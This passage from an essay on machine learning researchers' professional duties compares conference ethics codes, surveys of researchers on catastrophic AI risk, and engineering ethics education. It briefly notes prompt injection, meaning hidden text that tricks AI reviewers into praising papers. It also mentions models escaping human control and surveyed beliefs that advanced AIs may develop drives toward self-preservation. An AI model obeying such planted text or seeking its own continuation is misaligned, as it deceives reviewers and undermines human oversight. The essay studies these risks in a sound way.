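| Scientific excellence | No separate principle | Second of eight principles, before "Avoid harm" |
| Signs of system risk | Assess carefully, then report; if leaders don't act, whistleblowing may be necessary | Report, through the conference's process for concerns |
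| Disclosure of capabilities and problems | To the appropriate parties | To the appropriate parties, including anyone who may deploy the system |
| Systems with unpredictable risks | Reassess often, or don't deploy | No rule |

ICLR defines research broadly, though "researcher" sounds narrower than "computing professional". Its definition, taken from a British assessment of university research, is original investigation aimed at knowledge and understanding, including work for industry and the experimental development of new products. A researcher may be an employee, a contractor, a student or a project manager. Someone who invents a new way of training a commercial model is a researcher under this definition, even if Brooks would have called her a toolsmith.

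The added principle requires researchers to report their findings honestly and make their methods transparent and reproducible. Weber would have accepted this, and so would a good engineer. But the principles can conflict. Suppose a researcher finds a cheap way to give models a dangerous ability. Publishing every detail would meet the standard of reproducibility but may cause harm, while withholding the details would prevent anyone else from checking her result.

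The ACM Code gives no other aim equal rank with the public good, so a researcher who finds that advancing knowledge conflicts with the public good could settle the matter by putting the public good first. ICLR instead encourages research that "advances knowledge, public good and well-being", without saying which matters most.

In other respects ICLR's code is stricter than the ACM's. It defines harm as negative consequences, without the ACM's list of "unjustified" injuries and damage, so Becker's complaint about that word does not apply. It also requires researchers to tell anyone who may deploy a system about its limitations and potential problems. That would help with the divided responsibility that Widder and Nafus found, because the person who trains a model could no longer assume that the next company would discover its faults.

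ICLR also kept the duty to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm", word for word. It dropped the ACM's warning about capricious reports and the instruction to assess the situation first, so under the code as written, a researcher needs even less evidence to report a risk.

An ACM member reports a risk to her leaders, and may have to take it to a higher authority. ICLR instead refers a researcher to its own procedure, which covers papers and conduct that break its code and whose only stated penalty is refusing to let someone present a paper. If she is worried about a model her employer will start training next month, the conference's organisers can do almost nothing for her. She may disclose confidential information to the appropriate authorities only if it is evidence that somebody has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the code, and a model can be dangerous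 without anyone having done so.

ICLR's omissions are less significant than they may look, because its code also tells researchers to consult the codes of their institutions and professional bodies, and lists the ACM's and the AAAI's among those of broader relevance. The ACL and the AAAI can advise their members about a whole career, but a conference deals with people for only a few months at a time, so it is understandable that its organisers wouldn't tell them when to defy an employer. This explains most of the omissions, but not the unranked list of aims, since ICLR could have put the public good first without overstepping its role.

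The writers intended to review the code every year to begin with. The page still gives August 2020 as the date of the last review, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

### Two codes written for conferences

NeurIPS, the conference where Rahimi called machine learning alchemy, adopted its own code of ethics in April 2023. In *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, Samy Bengio, Luccioni and Raji wrote that the field's growing effect on the world had increased both its likely benefits and its risks. They thought researchers could often reduce harm through better practice, such as fuller documentation and more careful release of models.

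NeurIPS's rules on harm are blunter than ICLR's. They ask authors to consider whether anyone could foreseeably use their technology to "harm, injure or kill people", including through side effects and misuse. Authors should take concrete steps to prevent any serious accidents their work could cause, and should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. NeurIPS also refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. The ACM's code has no such ban, and its drafters took care not to exclude defence work.

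An author who took these rules seriously would have to consider loss of control, because it could kill people as a side effect of a method. But the rules mainly require her to think about the danger and describe it. If she concludes that her model might kill people and that she can't prevent it, they don't instruct her to stop or to tell anyone outside the conference. She must also supply enough information for others to reproduce her results, and the code doesn't specify whether that duty or the one about safeguards takes priority.

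The newest code comes from ECML PKDD, a European conference on machine learning and data mining, whose organisers drafted it in February 2026 on the model of ICLR's. ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026) moves scientific excellence from second place to first and explains it in seven detailed points, while "Avoid harm" is reduced to a two-word bullet point. Participants should still minimise threats to health and safety, but the code drops the duty to report signs that a system is dangerous. Instead, they must report violations of the law or of the code that they come across in confidential material, such as a paper under review.

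The organisers did add rules about AI. Authors must not make false claims "as the result of interaction with generative AI", and must cite only works that exist. ICML made a similar change for 2026, adding prompt injection to its examples of research misconduct. Prompt injection here means hidden text that tricks an AI reviewer into praising a paper. Both conferences were responding to problems AI was causing with their papers, and neither added a rule about how AI might affect the wider public.

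ICLR took wording for its code from the ACM's, and ECML PKDD then took wording from ICLR's. ICLR dropped the sentences on whistleblowing, deployment and the paramount public good, and ECML PKDD dropped the duty to report system risks. After these cuts, a code written for people who build systems applied mostly to people who write papers. The committees may have only wanted a shorter code, but they chose what to cut and kept the scientists' duties in full.

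### Speculative risks at ICML

ICML's rules directly address dangers that nobody can yet demonstrate. In its *Research Ethics* for 2026, ICML asks authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated" with their methods, applications or data, and to discuss them thoughtfully. But it doesn't expect them to deal fully with every risk, because some may lie beyond what a paper can reasonably cover, particularly those from "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways".

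The limit is fairly new. In 2024, ICML's *Publication Ethics* asked authors to explain their decisions and possible mitigations "whenever there are risks", with no exception for speculative ones. The exception appeared in the 2025 version and is unchanged in 2026. ICML relaxed other rules at the same time. For instance, it had expected authors writing about weapons to recommend ways of reducing the risks, and now it says they "may" do so where appropriate. So ICML probably wanted to ask less of authors in general rather than to single out catastrophic risk.

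There is a good case for the limit. Suppose a team invents an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, and it makes training any network 10 per cent cheaper. It could help train a program that detects cancer or a model that escapes human control. The team knows no more than other researchers about how likely such an escape is. If 500 papers like this each had to include a paragraph about human extinction, researchers would copy it from one another and readers would learn to skip it.

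A scientist could add that guesswork has no place in a research paper. ICML's call for papers requires authors to support every claim with reproducible experiments or sound theory, and few claims about extinction would pass. Reviewers know about optimisers but have no special competence to judge whether one might contribute to a disaster. The limit is also mild, because authors may still discuss speculative risks and must still discuss direct ones.

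The case against the exception is that catastrophic-risk claims are mostly about general-purpose methods, rather than narrow applications such as reading X-rays. If a catastrophe does come, it will probably come from research that the exception covers. Each team can truthfully report that its contribution was small, but together the teams may make possible a far more powerful model whose dangers none of their papers discussed. The university researcher who told Widder and Nafus about his general optimisation method reasoned in much this way.

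ICML also treats "unforeseeable" and "speculative" as the same. Nobody can discuss a truly unforeseeable danger, but people have been predicting for decades that humans might lose control of intelligent machines, and the governments' own survey of AI safety covers the possibility. This danger is speculative only in the sense that nobody has shown it will happen. When nobody can predict a system's risks, the ACM Code requires more of the people responsible for it, whereas ICML lets its authors write less.

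That comparison is slightly unfair, since the ACM's rule concerns systems in use and ICML's concerns the contents of a paper. ICML's exception seems right for the team with the optimiser, but it is much harder to defend for a team that has trained an unusually capable general-purpose model, because that team can test what its model does. ICML could keep the exception for methods and withdraw it for trained models above some level of ability. The exception would then depend on what the authors had built rather than on how speculative they consider the danger, since they have an interest in judging it speculative.

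A reviewer who disagreed with them would have some trouble saying so, because none of ICML's six categories for flagging ethical problems mentions accidents, loss of control or mass casualties. The closest category, inappropriate applications, gives weapons as an example.

### A ready-made impact statement

Every paper at ICML must also include a statement of its broader impact. The 2026 call for papers provides two sentences that authors may use verbatim where the consequences are well established. They may write that their paper presents "work whose goal is to advance the field of machine learning" and that it has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The 2025 call offered nearly the same text.

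ICML encourages authors to think about whether they should say more in their impact statement, and warns them that it will be visible if the paper is later flagged. The statement doesn't count towards the page limit, so discussing a danger takes no space from the rest of the paper. Ethics reviewers can comment on a flagged paper but can't reject it. The program chairs can reject it in extreme cases, however good the science is.

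The first sentence fairly summarizes how a scientist sees her work, because the only goal it states is to advance the field. A civil engineer who approved a bridge by noting many potential consequences, none of which she felt she must highlight, would not keep that responsibility for long. Most machine learning papers are nothing like bridges, and for a small theorem, saying that no consequence needs highlighting is probably more honest than inventing a worry. But a reader can't tell whether the researchers looked for dangers and found none or pasted in the text without looking.

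### Musk, LeCun and the word "researcher"

On 29 July 2025 Elon Musk abolished the distinction between researchers and engineers at his AI company xAI, NDTV reports. Aditya Gupta, an employee, had advertised on X that day for "researchers and engineers". Musk replied that the distinction was a thin disguise for "a two-tier engineering system" and that "researcher" was "a relic term from academia". He added that his rocket company SpaceX did more meaningful research on rockets and satellites than all the university laboratories on Earth without using "the pretentious, low-accountability term". Gupta then changed the advertisement to ask for "solid engineers".

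Musk had a point about accountability. The senior author who defended the gang-crime paper as "basic research" was using the term to take less responsibility for it. But it matters who holds engineers to account. Engineering codes make them accountable to the public for safety. Musk's posts didn't mention safety, and he seems to have meant that engineers must produce something that works. An engineer who is accountable in that sense for finishing a training run on time has a reason not to delay it when she notices something odd.

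LeCun, then at Meta, objected on LinkedIn. The Hans India's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun Warns Musk’s Plan to Merge Research* quotes his warning that companies which judge researchers and engineers by the same criteria risk "killing breakthrough innovation". He thought breakthroughs needed teams with long horizons and little interference from product managers, and he gave Bell Labs, IBM Research and Xerox PARC as examples. He may well have been right about how to get more inventions, but neither he nor Musk brought up what either kind of worker owes the public.

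Musk and LeCun had quarrelled about science the year before, when Musk was presenting xAI quite differently. In May 2024 he invited people to join if they believed in "understanding the universe" through a "maximally rigorous pursuit of the truth", which sounds like an appeal to scientists. LeCun mocked the offer, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Tim Higgins that EMEA Tribune (2024) reprinted. He wrote that recruits would have to put up with a boss who claimed their work would "kill everyone and must be stopped or paused". SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and Meta’s AI maestro Yann LeCun almost come to blows* (2024) reports that LeCun also described himself as "a scientist, not a business or product person".

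Musk asked what science LeCun had done in the past five years. LeCun answered that he had published more than 80 technical papers since January 2022, and the two then argued about whether unpublished work counts as science. LeCun wrote, "If it's not published, it's definitely not science." According to Benzinga, Musk replied that this was "one of the dumbest things anyone has ever said". After others objected too, LeCun explained that science progresses when people verify, reproduce and improve on one another's work, and that research not published in some form will probably have no impact.

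Musk was right about the first version. The Manhattan Project's physicists kept their calculations secret, but the calculations were still scientific. LeCun's second version is more sensible, and it matters for catastrophic risk. If a company's researchers announce that a model is safe but don't publish their tests, other scientists can't look for mistakes, so the public should give the announcement less weight than a published result. Researchers who work in secret also can't defend themselves by saying that a scientist's job is just to add to public knowledge.

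### Members of technical staff

Other companies avoid the argument by giving everyone the same title. The Hans India notes that OpenAI and Anthropic call their technical employees "members of technical staff", on the grounds that research and engineering now overlap too much to separate. Even xAI had used the title. HR Grapevine's *Meta's AI Chief publicly mocks Musk's xAI recruitment drive* (2024) described xAI's Igor Babuschkin as a member of technical staff more than a year before Musk said that there were only engineers. Bell Labs, the first of LeCun's examples, used the title for decades, so a shared title evidently doesn't prevent breakthroughs.

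By May 2026 LeCun had become more relaxed about the labels. In a post on X, LeCun (2026) wrote that an engineer tries solutions to a problem until one is good enough, aiming to ship a product. A scientist, he wrote, asks new questions, compares various answers and writes about them, using sound methods "or else peers will sneer". He added that both can be called researchers and that many people can do both kinds of work, because "these are activities, not identities". Prechelt had said much the same in reply to Brooks.

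This account is better than one that sorts people into two kinds, but it leaves out the part of engineering that matters most here, which is responsibility to the public. LeCun's engineer stops when the solution is "good enough", but LeCun doesn't say for whom. A structural engineer's design isn't good enough if it satisfies the client but the structure might fall on passers-by.

Job titles can still reveal how a company works. If researchers may publish and engineers may not, or if researchers choose the projects and engineers carry them out, a person's title affects how likely she is to notice a danger and whether she can do anything about it. Titles may also show what a company rewards. If a company gives everyone the same title, outsiders learn very little from it, and they would learn more by asking who can postpone a training run.

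Job titles can't determine what anyone owes the public. When Musk deleted the word "researcher", nobody at xAI gained a licence or agreed to a code of ethics, and the models became no safer or more dangerous. Even if Luegenbiehl and Davis are right that claiming to be an engineer brings duties, employees have to make that claim themselves, and their employer can't make it for them in a post on X. Otherwise, a company could reduce its staff's duties to the public by calling them researchers again.

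## What researchers say, and whether a code changes what they do

Codes of ethics and job titles are indirect evidence of how individual researchers see themselves, because committees write the codes and employers choose the titles. No published survey appears to have asked machine learning researchers directly whether they see themselves as scientists or engineers. The question isn't hard to ask, since engineering educators ask their students whether they consider themselves engineers.

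A few surveys have come close to asking whether machine learning researchers see themselves as scientists or engineers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers for their current position, and they could choose "research scientist", "research engineer" or both. But employers assign job titles, and at xAI a researcher's title could have changed to engineer without any change in her views. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) asked respondents whether they had ever considered themselves AI researchers. All but one had, but a researcher can be either a scientist or an engineer. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asked 524 machine learning researchers about trust and governance instead.

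The best evidence on how researchers see themselves still comes from a few interviews, such as Work's. Surveys show what researchers believe about catastrophic risk and whom they hold responsible, but nobody yet knows whether those who see themselves as engineers answer differently.

### Field's survey of experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closest to asking researchers about their duties. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, and 111 responded, a rate of about 10 per cent. About two-thirds of them worked in universities. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and about 77 per cent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". These are the average ratings for that statement and three others:

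| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

On average, even the industry respondents were closer to agreeing with the first statement than to neutral, and they were the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time.

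The differences between the groups are less reliable. All nine of Field's averages for safety researchers are exact multiples of 1/7, and all nine for industry are exact multiples of 1/14, so the groups probably had only seven and fourteen people. If three or four industry respondents had chosen the next higher answer, the gap between industry and academics on the first statement would have disappeared. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the survey. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

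It is also unclear what the 77 per cent were agreeing to. Someone can be concerned about a risk without doing anything about it. 43 per cent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. They weren't necessarily contradicting themselves, since a person can think a risk is exaggerated and still expect professionals to worry about it. But the result is better evidence that researchers accept catastrophic risk as a proper professional concern than that they think a catastrophe is likely.

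Field found two clusters of answers. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off if they misbehave, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also wanted more general and powerful AI sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view compared future AIs to a species rather than software, and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. This second group knew more about the theory of AI safety and were more likely to work on it.

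The survey can't isolate how seeing oneself as a scientist or an engineer affects whether one holds the agent view or the tool view. Field writes that people with the agent view were less likely to work in engineering roles. But one of the answers about careers was "industry engineer or researcher", so people in industry who saw themselves as scientists gave the same answer as those who saw themselves as engineers.

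Field also compares the two clusters to the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between two approaches to AI safety. The "engineering approach" starts from problems in existing systems, while the "philosophy approach" considers very advanced systems and allows thought experiments. Here "engineering" means a way of predicting future dangers, and someone could use it without accepting that public safety comes before everything else.

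Many respondents knew little about the arguments for catastrophic risk. For instance, 63 per cent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the idea were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

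Field's own experiment gives the suggestion little support. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not discuss extinction. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. But a few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

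One respondent complained that a passage had extrapolated from a graph, and wrote, "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." This is a rare case of a researcher appealing to their self-image as a scientist to reject a claim about catastrophic risk. The complaint may have been fair, but a rule against extrapolating is too strong, because Lund's engineers also had to extrapolate and were right about the O-rings.

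### Why a main worry is neither a probability nor a duty

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey that seems at first to contradict Field's. The team, at University College London, invited 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the 3,718 people who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, only 3 per cent named existential risk. More named malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) or the effect on jobs (7 per cent).

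The 3 per cent figure depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. They put 4.0 per cent of answers in a separate category for "alignment and control" and 1.0 per cent in another for human disempowerment. A permanent loss of human control is also a catastrophe, so the share of researchers whose main worry was catastrophic could be as high as 8.4 per cent, about the same as for misinformation. It could be higher still if some who wrote "malicious use" were thinking of engineered pandemics. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story" and notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents specified what kind of misuse they had in mind.

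Even a perfectly sorted list of researchers' main worries would not show how likely they think a catastrophe is. A mother who says bullying is her biggest worry about her son's school may still think a fire is possible and that the school needs fire exits. Similarly, a researcher may name misinformation because it is already happening, while believing that AI has a one in twenty chance of causing human extinction.

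According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers in a 2023 survey estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5 per cent. The mean was much higher, at 16.2 per cent, because some respondents gave very large numbers.

Critics of that survey object that its questions encouraged people to think about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part for this reason. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the survey treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. These objections are reasonable, but asking respondents for a single worry has the opposite fault, because it hides any danger they would have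 ranked second.

A person's main worry is even weaker evidence of their duty. A structural engineer may worry most about late deliveries and budgets and still be obliged to make sure the roof stays up. O'Donovan and colleagues asked about responsibility separately, and about two in three researchers thought the creators of an AI system should be responsible for what it does. That view is much closer to an engineer's than the remarks Orr and Davis heard in their interviews.

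The rest of the London survey makes this agreement look less firm. Nearly a quarter of the written answers were about how other people use AI, and O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of "a division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for research and society for its uses. A researcher could hold both views if she thinks the creators are the companies that sell the systems. That is easier to think in universities and research organisations, where more than three-quarters of the respondents worked.

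O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 AAAI members, in which about 77 per cent said they would rather design AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than pursue artificial general intelligence directly. An engineer would recognise that standard but would want to know who decides what is acceptable. Becker made a similar complaint about the ACM Code.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

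The London answers are more than two years old, and researchers' views may have changed since. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from around the world in three rounds in late 2025. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 types of risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so many of these judgements are much weaker than a claim about mass death or loss of control.

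The experts assigned the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Presumably most of them took "developers" to mean companies. They did not address how much of a company's responsibility belongs to an employee who is about to start a training run.

The newest surveys concern forecasts and policy. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a panel's predictions from May and June 2026. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This suggests much more alarm than the 3 per cent in London did, though the two surveys asked different questions. Researchers who support a slowdown can also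 keep working at full speed until somebody imposes one.

Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, describes an Anthropic researcher who quit in September, warning that the industry had not internalised the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. A resignation is stronger evidence of conviction than a survey response, but this example covers only one person.

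### What highly cited papers value

Ticking a box takes almost no effort, whereas researchers writing a conference paper have limited space and must choose what to include. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They went line by line and noted every quality that each paper's authors presented as desirable.

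Performance came up most often, in 96 per cent of the papers, followed by generalisation (89 per cent), building on past work (88), quantitative evidence (85), efficiency (84) and novelty (77). None of the papers mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Sixty-eight did not connect the work to any societal need. Ninety-eight did not mention any harm the work might do, one mentioned the possibility, and one discussed it.

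The popular values come from both engineering and science. Brooks's toolsmith would care about performance and efficiency, and a scientist about quantitative evidence, novelty and building on earlier results. But the authors almost never raised whether the work could hurt anyone, which is the first concern in engineering codes.

This does not prove that the authors were indifferent. As Birhane and colleagues point out, people write conference papers to persuade reviewers, so a researcher who worried about harm might have left it out because she expected no credit for it. The most cited papers may also be atypical, and the newest are from 2019, before conferences began to require impact statements. ICML now requires authors to include a statement about consequences, though they can paste in the two sentences it provides.

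Assigning values to sentences also takes judgement. When two of the annotators read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, after correcting for chance, about which values it contained. They agreed much more about harms, as expected, since nearly all the papers left them out. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) follows up this work with software, which can cover many more papers. But Birhane and colleagues had found that simple automatic methods missed subtly expressed values, and an abstract has little room to discuss harm.

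### Claiming benefits without defending them

Thirty-two of the 100 papers did mention a societal need, but only four gave a rigorous account of how the research would meet it. Kou, Calacci and Lin argue in *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) that researchers should have to defend such claims, because the claims help them gain money and influence. Their example is facial recognition, which researchers have described as convenient and close to human performance. Robert Williams was falsely arrested after such a system made a mistake.

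One of the excuses Kou and colleagues discuss is that defending social claims isn't a scientist's job, since scientists have no training in social questions. Kou and colleagues reply that there is a middle ground between doing everything and doing nothing, and that outside pressure can improve research. In the 1980s, for example, AIDS activists objected that the patients in medical trials were too similar, and scientists responded by developing a second valid kind of trial that was closer to ordinary medical practice.

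Another excuse is that authors could delete the claims. Kou and colleagues answer that readers, reviewers and funders would still assume the work was useful, so even a purely theoretical paper implies a social claim. This goes further than Kou's earlier argument, which covered only the claims that researchers choose to make. It seems to go too far, because an author can't be responsible for everything a reader might assume. The argument is more convincing when a researcher knows that a funder is paying for a benefit the researcher doesn't expect, and doesn't correct the funder.

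They set aside whether machine learning is science or engineering, and their argument doesn't depend on the answer. They also didn't count how many researchers make these excuses. They write mainly about promised benefits, but their reasoning also applies to claims about catastrophic risk. If a researcher writes in a grant application that her general method may one day help cure cancer, she can't fairly dismiss every distant harm from the same method as too speculative to mention.

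### Whether reading the ACM Code changes decisions

If researchers rarely bring up harm themselves, a code of ethics might prompt them to. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested a code's effect on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer and read 11 short stories, most based on dilemmas programmers had posted online. For each story, they chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

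The experimenters told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM Code, and showed them a short version of the code with a link to the full text. They told the rest only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the 11 stories, among either students or professionals.

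One story resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to detect official tests and cut emissions only during them. Of the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the Code were willing to write software of this kind, as were 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

These figures are discouraging, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect. With about fifty professionals in each group, the Code would have had to change roughly one answer in five to stand out clearly from chance. The comparison group had also just heard that their company cared about ethics, so McNamara and colleagues tested the Code against a general appeal to ethics rather than against nothing. The students saw the Code's second draft, which had a narrower duty to report dangers than the final version. Finally, all the participants were predicting their own behavior, and they might act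 differently with a manager waiting.

The experiment also tested only one of the ways a code might work. Luegenbiehl and Davis valued a code mainly because engineers could count on one another to follow it, and someone answering a questionnaire alone has no colleagues to count on. But a code can't work this way unless people know about it, and only 39 of the 105 professionals knew that the ACM had one.

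None of the stories was about mass death, and the participants were software developers, not machine learning researchers. A researcher might take a code more seriously if she thought many lives were at stake, or less seriously if she found the danger far-fetched, and the experiment can't show which. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that having everyone click to accept a code at conference registration will change much.

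Knowing about a real scandal may affect decisions more than a code does. Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen case, and none of them would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest teaching developers to notice when their own decisions resemble well-known scandals. However, students were not randomly assigned to know about Volkswagen, and those who follow the news may already have been more careful. Such teaching would also be limited for catastrophic risk, because no AI catastrophe has yet happened for researchers to recognise.

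### What engineering students learn to care about

Years among engineers ought to affect engineering students more than a few minutes reading a code. *Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010) followed 245 students who started engineering degrees in 2003 at MIT, the University of Massachusetts, Olin College and Smith College. Every year they answered questions about what mattered to them and what they thought mattered for a successful career.

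Between their first and third years, the students came to care less about the public side of engineering. On a scale from 1 to 5, the importance they gave to understanding the consequences of technology fell from 4.39 to 3.94, and to understanding how people use machines from 4.28 to 3.55. By the fourth year, improving society and helping people in need also mattered less to them personally. Yet the importance they gave to professional and ethical responsibilities fell only slightly, from 4.31 to 4.19.

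Cech blames the degree programmes, which the students thought emphasised mathematics, science and innovation far more than ethics and policy. Students who saw more emphasis on ethics in their first year did lose less of their concern. But this accounted for only about 5 per cent of the differences in how much students changed, and the students rated both their programmes and their values themselves. Cech also did not follow students in other subjects, who might have grown less idealistic too. The cause of the decline is therefore less certain than Cech suggests, although the decline itself is well documented.

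*Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, Cech's later article on the project, reached the same conclusion about the decline. Cech also surveyed the students 18 months after they graduated, and those who had gone into engineering jobs had not regained their interest in public welfare. Cech told EdTech Magazine, in *How Technology Creates Culture Disengagement* (2013), that these students had learned their profession's code. Cech, who had studied both engineering and sociology, told NSPE that professors and classmates found it odd when she asked about access and equality in engineering classes.

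These students were not machine learning researchers, many of whom trained in computer science, mathematics or physics. Still, Cech's results give reason to doubt that researchers will protect the public better if they think of themselves as engineers. The paramountcy clause is officially part of being an engineer, but students may instead pick up the habits of the engineers around them, including treating social questions as outside their field.

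Cech's later research is more encouraging. In *Learning to prioritize the public good*, Cech and Finelli (2024) surveyed a representative sample of practising US engineers. Those who had learned about their responsibilities to the public in engineering classes were more likely to understand them. According to an article by Goldenkoff and Cech, reprinted by Stuff, engineers with this training were 30 per cent more likely to have noticed an ethical problem at work and 52 per cent more likely to have acted on one. Training at work or through professional societies made comparatively little difference, and nearly a third of the engineers had never had any.

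If both percentages compare all the trained engineers with all the untrained, most of the benefit of training came from noticing problems. Engineers can act only on problems they have noticed, and among those who had noticed one, the trained would have been only about 17 per cent more likely to act. Noticing would matter a great deal for catastrophic risk, because researchers can't report a danger they haven't noticed. But this was a survey rather than an experiment, so engineers who already cared about the public may have chosen more of these classes or remembered them better.

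In a smaller study, *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals’ Reasoning*, Cech and Finelli asked 120 engineers to imagine that a supervisor had falsified data on the design of a phone camera. Those who had training in their public responsibilities were less likely to call the falsification irrelevant to their work and less uncomfortable about reporting it. Cech and Finelli recruited the engineers through a website that pays people for small tasks, and again the training was not randomly assigned.

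Cech's team interviewed 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering about AI. Of the people in this research, these students most resemble future machine learning researchers. Most were deeply concerned about AI's dangers, though they talked mainly about privacy, bias and military uses. Most also felt unprepared to deal with these dangers, and about a third were dismissive of ethics classes. One thought an engineer's job was to design a thing and tell people how to use it, and that misuse was not the engineer's concern. When the interviewers asked another student about feeling equipped to respond to an unethical situation, the student replied, "Flat out no", and asked whether they knew whom to go to.

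Cech and Finelli now teach a course on such situations. According to Michigan Engineering's *Educating people-first engineers* (2024), it covers what whistleblowing involves and how to write a newspaper opinion article.

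## How much evidence a claim of catastrophe needs

A researcher who notices a possible danger, or hears someone else describe one, must decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on. The habits of scientists and engineers conflict most in this decision. A scientist doesn't accept a claim until someone has established it, while an engineer doesn't approve a design until someone has shown that it is safe. If tests of a new model are inconclusive, the scientist will probably carry on unless she thinks further, because nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. The engineer will stop because nobody has shown that it is safe.

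The two may agree about every test result, but they disagree about whether the burden of proof falls on those who say a system is dangerous or those who say it is safe.

Neither habit works in every case. Someone who left buildings only after confirming that they were on fire would eventually leave one too late. An engineer who had to be certain a bridge was safe would never build one, since any bridge could fall. Both need to know how likely a danger must be before it is worth acting on, which depends on how much harm would come from ignoring a real danger or acting on a false alarm.

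### When a warning is worth heeding

Let p be the probability that a warning is true. Let M be the cost of ignoring the warning if it is true, and F the cost of heeding it if it is false. On average, someone who ignores the warning loses p × M, and someone who heeds it loses (1 − p) × F. So she should heed it when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, so the threshold is

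p > F / (F + M)

Suppose that postponing a training run because of a false warning would do 1 unit of harm, and that ignoring a true warning would do 99. The researcher should then postpone if the chance that the warning is true is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. If the chance is 5 per cent, ignoring the warning does 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 units of harm on average and postponing does 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so she should postpone. If the chance is only 0.5 per cent, ignoring the warning does 0.495 units and postponing does 0.995, so she should go ahead.

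Jeffrey's skater made the same kind of calculation before stepping onto the ice. If the researcher gives the warning a 5 per cent chance of being true, she thinks it is almost certainly false, but she should still act on it, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. She can therefore doubt as a scientist whether the model is dangerous and still take precautions as an engineer would.

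M should include only the harm that heeding the warning would prevent. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and postponing the run would do 1 unit whether or not the warning is true. If postponing would certainly prevent the catastrophe, M is 100 − 1 = 99, as before. If it would work only half the time, M is 50 − 1 = 49, and the threshold rises to 2 per cent. If it would work one time in a hundred, because another company would build the same model anyway, M is 1 − 1 = 0, and the researcher gains nothing by postponing even if she is certain the warning is true.

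This is the best version of the excuse that if she doesn't do it, someone else will. It also supports Luegenbiehl and Davis's case for a shared rule, because postponing works much better when researchers at other companies postpone too.

### What a significance level measures

Scientists often call a result significant at the 5 per cent level. This figure is the test's false-alarm rate, which is easy to confuse with the probability that a claim is true. That probability depends on the false-alarm rate, but also on how common the danger is and how good the test is at detecting it.

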